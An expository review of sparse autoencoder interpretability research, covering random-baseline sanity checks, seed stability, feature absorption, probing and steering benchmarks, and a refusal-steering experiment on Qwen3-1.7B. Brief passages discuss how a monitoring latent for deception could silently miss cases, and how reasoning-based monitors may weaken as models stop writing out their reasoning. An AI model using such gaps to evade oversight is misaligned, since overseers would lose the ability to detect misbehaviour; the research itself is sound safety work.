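Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and restricted the SAE. Their main tests used the residual stream at layer 12 of the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens of web text. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** Each latent keeps a random direction dᵢ throughout training. The encoder still learns when the latent should fire.
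- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights stay random, so each latent responds to a random direction in the activations. Training sets only the activation threshold and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction dᵢ starts at random and may move, but its cosine with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

In the main comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability (against 0.90), 0.69 on probing (against 0.72) and 0.73 on editing (against 0.72). Probing means classifying texts, for example by sentiment or topic, from the single most useful latent. Guessing would score 0.5 on this test. Editing means swapping latent values to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

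The headline result uses the best baseline for each measure. The result is less dramatic when the scores are considered separately. The table covers BatchTopK with an L0 of 160. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch.

| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
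| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

No baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The soft-frozen decoder matched it at editing and nearly matched it on interpretability, but did worse at probing. The frozen decoder came close at probing but was far behind at editing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

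The editing score averages success at changing the targeted fact and success at preserving the others. Making no edit scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is only slightly better than no edit. At layer 19, the fully trained SAE scored 0.51 and every baseline scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test could hardly have distinguished a good dictionary from a useless one at that layer.

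Korznikov and colleagues ran significance tests across three random seeds on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence of equality. Most of these results therefore don't support saying that the random baselines match the trained SAE.

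The probing result still casts doubt on that test, because latents with random directions scored 0.69, only 0.03 below learned ones. Among more than 70,000 latents, some will correlate with almost any property, so finding one good latent for sentiment does not establish that the SAE isolated the model's representation of sentiment.

### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline overall, and it is not purely random. If r is a latent's starting direction, the furthest it can move is to

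d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction of length one at right angles to r. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, the result still has length one, but training has chosen a component of length 0.6. If a feature of the model is perpendicular to r, the latent can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. The best of 73,728 purely random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically reach only about 0.09.

A sum of latents can also point mainly along a feature when no single latent does. Suppose 16 active latents with equal values all move towards the same feature. Their learned parts add up to 16 × 0.6 = 9.6, while their random parts mostly cancel and have a combined length of about √16 × 0.8 = 3.2.

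Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is about 5 in 10³¹⁶. A close match by luck is therefore practically impossible, but training can still add partial alignment.

Their tests with tighter limits help determine how much the learned component matters. The first row below adds the frozen decoder with the same kind of random start.

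| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | Any | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The researchers stress that probing and editing change little between limits of 0.80 and 0.95. But allowing a learned component of just 0.31 raised editing from 0.56 in the frozen row to 0.68, and explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69. Probing did not show a similar rise. Much of the baseline's success at editing and explaining variance therefore depends on what it learned.

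The other baselines also contain learned parts. Both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, which determines when a latent fires, and the interpretability score measures only that. In the headline comparison, the frozen decoder's random directions were also sampled to match the covariance of Gemma's activations, which raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57.

These objections do not refute the narrower claim that an SAE can do well on interpretability and editing even if none of its directions closely matches a feature of the model. The scores therefore cannot, on their own, justify treating dᵢ as the direction the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict on SAEs.

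### Recovering features that are known in advance

With artificial data, researchers can check recovered directions against the true ones. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with 20 features active on average. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, which matched the true values.

When all features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs had an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

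A more realistic version made some features much rarer than others, from about one activation in 16 samples to one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations here, which helps to explain how an SAE can reconstruct so much while missing most of the features.

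These percentages are not estimates for real models, partly because the artificial space is very crowded. With 20 features of equal strength active in 100 dimensions, random overlaps disturb each feature's measured strength by about √(20/100), or 45%. With 160 active in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the disturbance would be 26%. The artificial features were also independent, although the researchers argue that realistic correlations would make recovery even harder. TopK's large advantage did not carry over to Gemma 2 2B, where its frozen versions were again competitive.

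Synthetic results can also depend on seemingly minor choices. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, trained SAEs on two rescaled versions of the same artificial data. The average cosine between learned and true features was 0.506 with one scaling and 0.913 with the other. Which scaling worked better depended on how they generated the data. Synthetic tests can show that good reconstruction does not guarantee recovery of the true features, but they cannot show how often recovery fails in a language model.

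### Whether the same latents come back

If an SAE finds the model's own features, retraining it from different random weights should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random seed. They then paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

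Two SAEs trained with different random seeds shared 42% of their latents. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap was lower for wider dictionaries and for more active latents, and it grew with longer training. It was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the earliest layers and the last layer. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%.

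Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. The closest latent in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and fired on fragments of words, often in foreign languages. So a latent with a good explanation may not reappear in another training run, and a single run misses interpretable latents that another would find.

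Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used up to 96 seeds to estimate the probability that each latent returns in another run. Their matching rule was more lenient, requiring only a cosine of 0.7 between decoder directions. They called a latent stable if it returned in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it returned in at most 5%. The table gives their results for TopK SAEs on the residual stream.

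| Model and layer | Stable, 16,384 latents | Unstable, 16,384 latents | Stable, 65,536 latents | Unstable, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 of 12 | 34% | 22% | 39% | 9% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 of 12 | 45% | 8% | 43% | 5% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 of 12 | 51% | 6% | 32% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 of 26 | 65% | 4% | 59% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 of 26 | 56% | 1% | 48% | 2% |
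| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 of 26 | 68% | 0.5% | 51% | 2% |

Gemma 2 2B did better than the two much smaller models, which is encouraging for work on 1B-class models. But three models are too few to establish a trend with size, and the Llama result points the other way. More training data helps only up to a point. At layer 7 of GPT-2, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% even after 10 billion tokens.

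Stability also depends on the activation rule. At the same layer, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had 81% stable latents and 0.3% unstable ones, compared with 52% and 10% for TopK SAEs. The ReLU SAEs had lower explained variance (0.83 against 0.89), but that may be a reasonable tradeoff for a researcher who wants to name individual latents.

Unstable latents fired less often than stable ones and mattered less to the model on average. Removing four times as many of them did much less damage. Their explanations mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable latents. The lower importance of unstable latents seems to conflict with Delisle and Tan's finding that the most important latents at layer 6 of GPT-2 rarely returned. However, they looked at the top 50 latents, which a few massive activations had distorted, while Gerasimov and colleagues averaged over large random samples.

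An unstable latent may still describe something real. The unstable latents in different runs pointed in different directions but occupied much the same region of activation space. Any two perpendicular axes in a plane describe it equally well, so two runs can find the same plane but different axes. In an artificial test with 20 features hidden in a single plane, SAEs found the plane reliably but found each feature only about a quarter of the time. In such cases, it makes sense to draw conclusions about the region rather than about one latent.

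Stability also distinguishes a trained model from a random one, which interpretability scores failed to do. When the team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but automatic explanations could still score well.

Training SAEs from the same random seed can distort comparisons between layers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in *Gemma Scope* started from the same seed, so some of the similarity between dictionaries for neighbouring layers may come from the shared seed.

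### No single correct dictionary

Even a perfectly reproducible dictionary would depend on its width. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, 2025) asked whether any width gives a canonical list of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of features that do not break down into smaller ones. They trained ReLU SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small.

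These SAEs came fairly close to uniqueness, since 94% of latents had a counterpart in another SAE of the same width, but they were not complete. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no counterpart in the SAE half as wide, including one that fired on "make sure". Adding these new latents to the smaller SAE reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so they held information that it had missed. The same pattern appeared at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

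To test whether latents break down further, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

This part of the argument is weaker. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, which leaves much of a typical latent unexplained. A direction for Einstein might also resemble those for Germany and science because the model uses them in similar contexts, even if the model has a separate feature for Einstein. But the finding about completeness is enough to undermine the idea that one dictionary lists all of a model's features. They advise trying several widths and choosing one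 that suits the task.

As dictionaries divide features more finely, a single feature can split into several latents. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for latents in Gemma 2 2B that detect a word's first letter. At layer 0, they found one latent for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". This feature splitting does little harm, because a researcher can find both latents and combine them.

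Feature absorption is harder to notice. At layer 3, one latent fired on most words starting with "s" but not on "short". Instead, a latent for the word "short" fired, and its direction included a small "starts with s" component. This component was about a fifth as large as in the main latent, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about the same amount. Setting the "short" latent to zero strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect disappeared after the researchers removed the "starts with s" component from the latent.

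Sparsity explains why training favours this arrangement. Let s be the direction for "starts with s" and w a perpendicular direction for everything else about "short", both of length one. The activation is s + w, and an SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

| Latents used for "short" | Values | Active latents | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| s and w | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2λ |
| (s + w)/√2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41λ |

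Both reconstructions are perfect, but either kind of sparsity rule favors the single latent. The main latent then stays inactive exactly where a more specific latent replaces it. In a toy model with four features, Chanin and colleagues found no absorption when the features were independent. Absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another, as "short" occurs only with an initial "s".

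They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including their own for Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-0.5B, and changing the width or L0 did not remove it. This is a serious problem for monitoring, because a latent for deception could fire on most deceptive texts but fail to fire on one particular kind, and the examples that activate it most strongly would never show this failure.

### Controls that a small study can afford

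A single run in the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on one A100. The following set of controls adds five training runs, which would take about 60 hours at that rate. With 100 million tokens per run, the five runs together would take about 12 hours if time is proportional to the amount of text.

| Control | Extra runs | Result that should cause doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Same SAE on the model with randomised weights, keeping the embeddings | 1 | Similar latents appear, with similar scores and token entropy |
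| Frozen decoder on the trained model | 1 | The finding survives with random directions |
| Two more seeds | 2 | The latent under study does not return |
| One other width | 1 | The latent splits, or stops firing on some examples |
| A probe for the same property | 0 | The probe detects cases where the latent is silent |

Every run should use the same text, settings and number of tokens as the original. A random model that keeps the trained embeddings is a stricter control, because it retains what the original model learned about individual words. If the budget allows, adding the soft-frozen decoder and the frozen encoder completes the set that Korznikov and colleagues recommend. They advise reading the gap on each measure separately instead of giving a dictionary a single pass or fail.

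Which control to run first depends on the claim. Researchers who report that a 1B-class model has learned a kind of feature should start with the random-weights control. Those who name one latent and build on it most need dictionaries trained with additional seeds. A researcher with a downloaded dictionary and no budget for training can still calculate token entropy, fit a probe and read the examples that the latent missed. If a collection includes dictionaries trained with several seeds, checking whether the latent reappears takes very little work.

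## Tests of whether features predict and control behaviour

A latent that reappears in every training run and fires on many different words may still not help predict or change what a model does. Some researchers therefore test SAEs on tasks that have their own standard of success, such as sorting texts correctly or making a model refuse a request, and compare them with simpler methods on the same tasks.

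Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) collected tests of this kind in *SAEBench*, which scores SAEs on eight measures. They found that gains on the usual technical measures, such as reconstruction at a given sparsity, did not reliably lead to better performance on practical tasks.

### Detecting a known property

An ordinary probe on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B learns one weight for each of the 2,304 numbers in the residual stream. With only 50 labelled texts, it can easily fit patterns that occur in those texts by chance. An SAE probe first picks a few latents, say ten, whose activations differ between the two classes, and learns one weight for each. If one of these latents closely matches the property in question, the SAE probe should need fewer examples and be less affected by wrong labels.

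In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) tested this idea, mostly on Gemma 2 9B, under four difficult conditions: few labelled examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test texts unlike the training texts. SAE probes did best on some datasets, but this is weak evidence because any extra method will sometimes come first by chance. In a stricter test, they added SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods, and no combination they tried consistently improved the set as a whole. Simple methods also matched SAEs at finding spurious correlations, spotting poor-quality datasets and classifying from several tokens at once, three tasks where SAEs had looked promising.

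The researchers had hoped for the opposite result. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe how SAEs repeatedly looked better at first but lost their advantage once the team found a strong baseline. They knew of only three earlier cases, each a detailed study of one example, in which SAEs had helped with a practical task: removing bias from a classifier, finding misaligned features in a model of people's preferences, and stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled data were scarce.

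In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Linear probes did better than dictionary features on requests that differed from the training examples, where a dictionary of clean concepts should have been especially useful. The probes also need much less compute.

Probes beat SAEs in small models too. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences from a grammar so that they knew each sentence's voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present-tense, positive and scientific. They trained probes and several kinds of SAE at layer 3 of the six-layer Pythia-70M and layer 13 of the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, using up to 382,459 sentences, and tested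 them on another 1,007.

For each value of a property, such as "science", the team chose the single latent whose activation correlated best with it. Probes generally did much better than these latents in both models, except when the training sentences almost completely confounded two properties. For most SAE designs, combining about ten latents recovered most of the difference, so the information was present but spread over several latents. Tests based on a single latent have a further weakness, because Korznikov and colleagues found that latents with random directions did nearly as well on them.

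A researcher who has labelled examples of the property they are looking for should therefore start with a probe, as Mueller and colleagues also recommend.

### Changing one concept and leaving the others alone

A latent for science writing would be more useful if turning it up made the text more scientific and changed nothing else. Most latents in Mueller and colleagues' experiment responded to only one of the four properties, so the latents looked well suited to this kind of control.

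The team set the best latent for each property value to five times its highest activation in the training data, ran the remaining layers, and used probes at the last layer to measure which values had changed. They also added back the part of the activation that the SAE could not reconstruct, so that any change came from the steered latent.

They summarised the side effects of each latent with a ratio:

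selectivity = |change in the target value| / sum of |changes in all values of other properties|

If turning up the science latent raises the log-odds of "science" by 2 and changes the seven values of voice, tense and sentiment by a total of 4, its selectivity is 2/4 = 0.5. A second ratio, independence, divides the same increase by the changes that other properties' latents cause in "science". The table gives the averages for SAEs trained on sentences in which science and positive sentiment were almost unrelated.

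| SAE design | Pythia-70M, independence | Pythia-70M, selectivity | Gemma 2 2B, independence | Gemma 2 2B, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

These numbers look worse than they are, because the denominator adds up the changes in seven to nine unrelated values. At a selectivity of 0.45, each unrelated value moves on average about a quarter to a third as much as the target. At 0.25 it moves about half as much, which is a serious side effect. But the ReLU SAEs in this experiment were hardly sparse, since about half of their latents were active on a typical input, so the TopK results are a fairer guide to what SAEs can do.

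The scores are also unstable. The independence score for TopK in Gemma 2 2B rose from 0.43 to 0.76 when the training sentences strongly linked science with positive sentiment, even though that link should have made the two harder to separate. Small differences between designs therefore mean little. Averages hide large differences between concepts. In Pythia-70M, the most selective TopK latent scored 1.01.

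The side effects of two latents added up. If steering one latent changes a score by 2 and steering another changes it by 0.5, steering both changes it by 2.5. The sum of the separate effects explained at least 98% of the variation in the combined effects. So a latent disturbs unrelated properties without interacting with other latents. Mueller and colleagues apply this to studies of circuits, where two groups of latents may each affect the other's property even if the groups don't interact.

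Steering at five times the highest normal activation is very strong, and weaker steering might have fewer side effects. The probes also measure the model's last layer, not the text it writes. In one sample from Gemma 2 2B, steering towards science changed the continuation of "Once upon a time," from an anecdote about a box of pencils to a story about a girl with congenital heart disease. Samples from Pythia-70M are harder to judge because the model kept repeating "the one who is" even without steering.

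### Steering compared with simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares SAE steering with simpler ways of making Gemma 2 2B and 9B write about a given concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. SAEs were not competitive at steering or at detecting concepts. For one of the simpler methods, difference in means, researchers average the activations on texts with the concept, subtract the average on texts without it, and use the result as a direction. This requires labelled texts but no SAE.

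Part of the problem was how researchers chose the latents. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, found that the latents that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output. A latent that fires on texts about Paris, for instance, may do little to make the model write about Paris. When they discarded latents with little effect on the output, SAE steering improved by a factor of two to three and became competitive with supervised methods.

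This closes much of the gap in strength but may not make steering more precise. Mueller and colleagues repeated their experiment with latents chosen by a gradient score like the one ScopeSAE uses to choose layers. In both models, these latents had much larger effects on their targets but were slightly less selective.

The model's weights also partly indicate which latents will affect the output. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared each latent's decoder direction with the table that the model uses to score the next token, to find the tokens that the latent promotes most. They counted a latent as aligned with a group of tokens if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its influence was concentrated on a few tokens. A latent that promotes "trust", "trusted" and "distrust" would qualify.

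In Gemma 2 2B, about 24% of latents passed this test. The share was high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again near the end. Latents from intermediate layers are therefore less likely than those from late layers to promote a recognisable group of words. This may be one reason why steering has been disappointing when it uses intermediate-layer latents chosen by what activates them.

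Liu and Deng checked these predictions by removing latents, though only in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They paired each aligned latent with an unaligned one of matching size that fired at the same position. Removing the aligned latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change in the score of the associated token was 0.8 to 7.1 for aligned latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for unaligned ones. Near the last layer, this result is largely expected, because the residual stream carries the latent's direction almost directly to the output. The result is weaker evidence about latents that work through later layers. For those, a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour.

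### Steering Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal

He and colleagues tried to make the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B refuse every request, harmful or not. To find a latent for this, they used a single exchange in which a user asked how to hack into a computer system and the assistant declined. They kept the latents at layer 18 of 28 that were active on at least five tokens of the reply, tried each one and selected the most effective, number 10661. They then added a multiple of its decoder direction to the residual stream at every token except the first.

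| Requests | Refused without steering | Refused with latent 10661 |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest, unsafe | 59.5% | 76.0% |
| XSTest, safe | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| WildGuard, unsafe | 26.3% | 40.1% |
| WildGuard, safe | 4.3% | 18.3% |
| Mixed set, unsafe | 41.7% | 66.7% |
| Mixed set, safe | 0.9% | 10.6% |

Steering with the latent raised the refusal rate on all six sets, so the latent clearly influences refusal. But the stated aim was to make the model refuse everything, and it still answered more than 80% of safe requests. The latent is also not very precise as a safety measure, since the refusal rate on WildGuard rose by 14 percentage points for both safe and unsafe requests.

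He et al. counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of 12 phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" or "I can't". This method would miss "That is illegal and I won't help", and it would count "I'm sorry to hear that, here is how to do it" as a refusal. The second error is a particular concern because the team chose a latent that fires on a reply beginning with "I'm sorry, but I cannot". Steering with this latent could make the model produce those words more often without making it withhold more information.

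The scoring also makes the control hard to interpret, because a keyword count records both nonsense and a helpful answer to a harmful request as failures to refuse. When the team steered with a random latent, refusals of unsafe requests fell to 0.9% on WildGuard and 0.3% on the mixed set. The team took this as evidence that the choice of latent matters, but the random latent may have just damaged the text. There is no obvious reason why a random direction should remove refusals in particular, and refusals also fell almost to zero when the team steered too strongly with the chosen latent. Reading a sample of the responses would show whether they were nonsense or helpful answers.

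He and colleagues compared the latent only with a random latent and no steering. They did not compare it with the difference-in-means direction for refusal that they had already calculated to choose the layer, which is the comparison most relevant to the *AxBench* result. Their results therefore do not establish that the SAE improved on the simpler direction. They also chose the steering strength after seeing refusal rates on the same three collections, so the figures in the table probably overstate the effect somewhat.

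### A circuit for singular and plural verbs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how several latents may together produce a model's prediction for one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents and the predicted token, and its arrows show the estimated contribution of each node to the nodes it points to. Researchers test the graph by changing one of the latents and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

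Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, followed this approach for a simple problem in Pythia-70M. After "The man I saw yesterday", the model should prefer "is" to "are", although the subject is four words back. They predicted that the model solves it in five steps:

1. The activation for "man" includes a direction for singular nouns, which may come straight from the embedding table.
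2. In a later layer, an attention head converts it into a form that the head can pass on.
3. At "yesterday", the same head puts much of its weight on the subject, "man", and copies the information across.
4. The attention sublayer's last matrix turns this information into a direction for producing a singular verb.
5. That direction overlaps with the output vectors of "is", "has" and "does", so those words score higher than their plural forms.

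They trained SAEs on the attention and MLP outputs of all six layers, and smaller SAEs on parts of individual attention heads, to look for latents at each step. They tested the circuit on several kinds of sentence in which a phrase or clause, such as "in the park" after "the men", separates the subject from the verb.

Removing the plural latents from a plural subject made Pythia-70M produce singular verbs, and the reverse change made it produce plural ones. The corresponding latents for singular nouns and verbs had weaker effects, so the prediction was only partly right. The model seems to mark plural nouns and treat the singular as the default, which linguists call a privative system. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

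Some details would have been hard to predict. One latent in the embedding table responded mainly to plural nouns for people, such as "children". Another, in the attention output of layer 4, affected the verb only when other words separated the verb from its subject. Other latents in Pythia-70M fired on plural nouns, but changing them did not affect the verb. A study based only on when latents fire would have included those in the circuit.

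Solinsky and Pakhomov also found that two common shortcuts were unreliable. Testing a single pair of verbs, such as "has" and "have", does not separate number from other choices, such as tense. Gradients did not reliably predict what happened when they changed a latent by a realistic amount. Researchers who use gradients to draw the arrows of an attribution graph should therefore confirm the important arrows by intervention. Grammatical number is an unusually easy case, since every sentence has a correct answer and linguists already know what to look for.

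### Detection and discovery

The weak results on practical tasks have led researchers to disagree about what SAEs are for. Sam Marks, who had helped train the early SAEs for Pythia-70M, argued in an online discussion of the Google DeepMind results that probing is a poor test of a dictionary. Even a perfect list of a model's features might not help a classifier generalise, Marks argued, because an ordinary probe can already find a good direction from labelled data.

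Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that latents are calculated from the activations, so they cannot contain more information than the activations do. The dictionary may also reflect the model's own concept of harm, which could differ slightly from the definition in the test data. An SAE probe would then score lower because it followed the model's concept. This participant suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading part of it. That would suit small models well, because their behaviour supplies the labels.

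A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly lower score would have been acceptable, but such a large gap suggested that the SAEs had missed the right concept. The team also changed its view because SAEs had failed at other tasks and had known defects, such as feature absorption. The few successes seemed to be either artificial or cases of discovery.

The strongest argument for SAEs is that, unlike probes, which find only what someone has thought to label, they need no labels and can suggest properties that nobody had listed. The latent for plural nouns that refer to people is a modest example. However, other methods can also suggest properties, with less effort. Another member of the DeepMind team compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which find useful groupings without revealing the true structure of the data. He wrote that it was unclear whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses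 than methods that need no access to a model's internals.

Marks attributed only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding unexpected problems. He saw more value in controlling a known influence when no data isolate it. In one experiment, Marks and colleagues studied a classifier that was meant to identify people's professions from their biographies but relied partly on gender. They read examples for the latents and removed the latents related to gender, without needing gender labels. Simply deleting gendered words later proved to work well too. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than it seemed, but maintained that the approach could still help where no such shortcut exists.

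The probing results are good evidence against using SAEs to detect a property that already has labels, but much weaker evidence about discovery, which requires a different test. Researchers could give two groups the same small model and the same amount of time, let only one group use an SAE, and count how many of each group's findings hold up when someone intervenes on the model.

### Changes of priority at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

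After the results on harmful intent and other work, Smith and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team would give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority for the time being. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues described a wider shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems that directly affect AI safety. They recommend choosing a measurable task, trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing something more complex only if these fail. The team still did some work on SAEs, and some of the same people produced *Gemma Scope 2* that year.

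Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them down into interpretable parts. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now concentrates more on work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text has been more successful and supports monitors that Anthropic already uses, but those monitors are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

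Lindsey also gives reasons for the change of priorities that have little to do with how well SAEs work. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may become a less effective way to catch misbehaviour. Several incidents of misbehaviour have also created a need for people who can investigate what a model was doing internally. These concerns are about the most capable models, so the change is only indirect evidence about dictionaries for small ones.

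### Few tests at one billion parameters

Of the experiments described here, only the refusal study clearly used a 1B-class model, Qwen3-1.7B. Mueller et al. and Solinsky and Pakhomov both tested Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, which is more than 30 times as large, but no model between those sizes. The smallest model in *AxBench* was Gemma 2 2B, and Liu and Deng removed latents only in models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. None of these studies tested Llama-3.2-1B or Gemma 3 1B, although both have public SAEs.

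The experiment with four known properties would be the easiest to repeat, because its code and data are public and its test set is small. Researchers could run it on Gemma 3 1B at layers 7, 13 and 17 with existing SAEs, and add a difference-in-means direction as a baseline. This would also show whether the middle layer gives the most precise control. The original experiment could not show this because its standard SAEs covered only one layer of each model.

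## The same measurement on models of different sizes

Most of the experiments so far used only one or two models, so it is hard to tell how much their results depend on size. Some researchers have repeated one measurement on several models. The value of this comparison depends on the models chosen, because a large and a small model may also differ in their training text, or developers may have used the large one to help train the small one.

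### Sparse probes in seven Pythia models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for more than 100 features in the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They studied neurons because SAEs were not yet widely used on language models. The Pythia models suit a comparison of sizes unusually well because their developers trained them all on the Pile, for the same number of steps and with the text in the same order, without distillation from a larger model.

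Pythia models of different sizes can differ in both depth and width. Pythia-410M has 24 layers and a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions, while Pythia-1B has 16 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. A difference in the measurement between these two models could come from Pythia-1B's greater width or its smaller depth.

A k-sparse probe on one layer of Pythia-1B uses at most k of the layer's 8,192 neurons. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without a feature. They trained a probe on those neurons, kept the ones with the largest weights, and retrained, repeating this as they reduced k from 256 to 1. If a probe on one neuron does almost as well as a probe on 256, the feature is concentrated in that neuron.

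They scored each probe by its F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases detected):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A neuron that fires on 90 of 100 French texts and on 30 other texts has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.82.

A single neuron may score low because the feature is in superposition or because it is a combination of simpler features. A model could represent "living female footballer" with separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing football, and then only the three together would score well. Some properties needed far more neurons. Probes for false statements needed about 1,024 to reach 90% accuracy, and Gurnee and colleagues suspected that they were detecting endings to which the model had given a low probability.

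### Word pairs in early layers and contexts in middle layers

This study produced the evidence for superposition mentioned earlier, in which three neurons together picked out a compound word. It covered 21 compounds, such as "social security", and compared texts containing each compound with texts containing only one of its two words. Many individual neurons distinguished the two kinds of text almost perfectly. On a much larger body of text, however, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. For one such neuron in Pythia-70M, the 20 strongest examples left out most of these phrases.

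Superposition works well for word pairs because only one pair can end at any given token. Suppose three neurons each fire on "social security" and on 100 other pairs, with little overlap between their lists. "Social security" activates all three neurons, while most other pairs activate at most one, so the sum of the three activations identifies "social security".

A neuron used this way should have large input weights and a strongly negative bias, which keeps it off until several inputs arrive together. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern mainly in the first quarter of the layers, across the Pythia model sizes. The weights are only indirect evidence of superposition.

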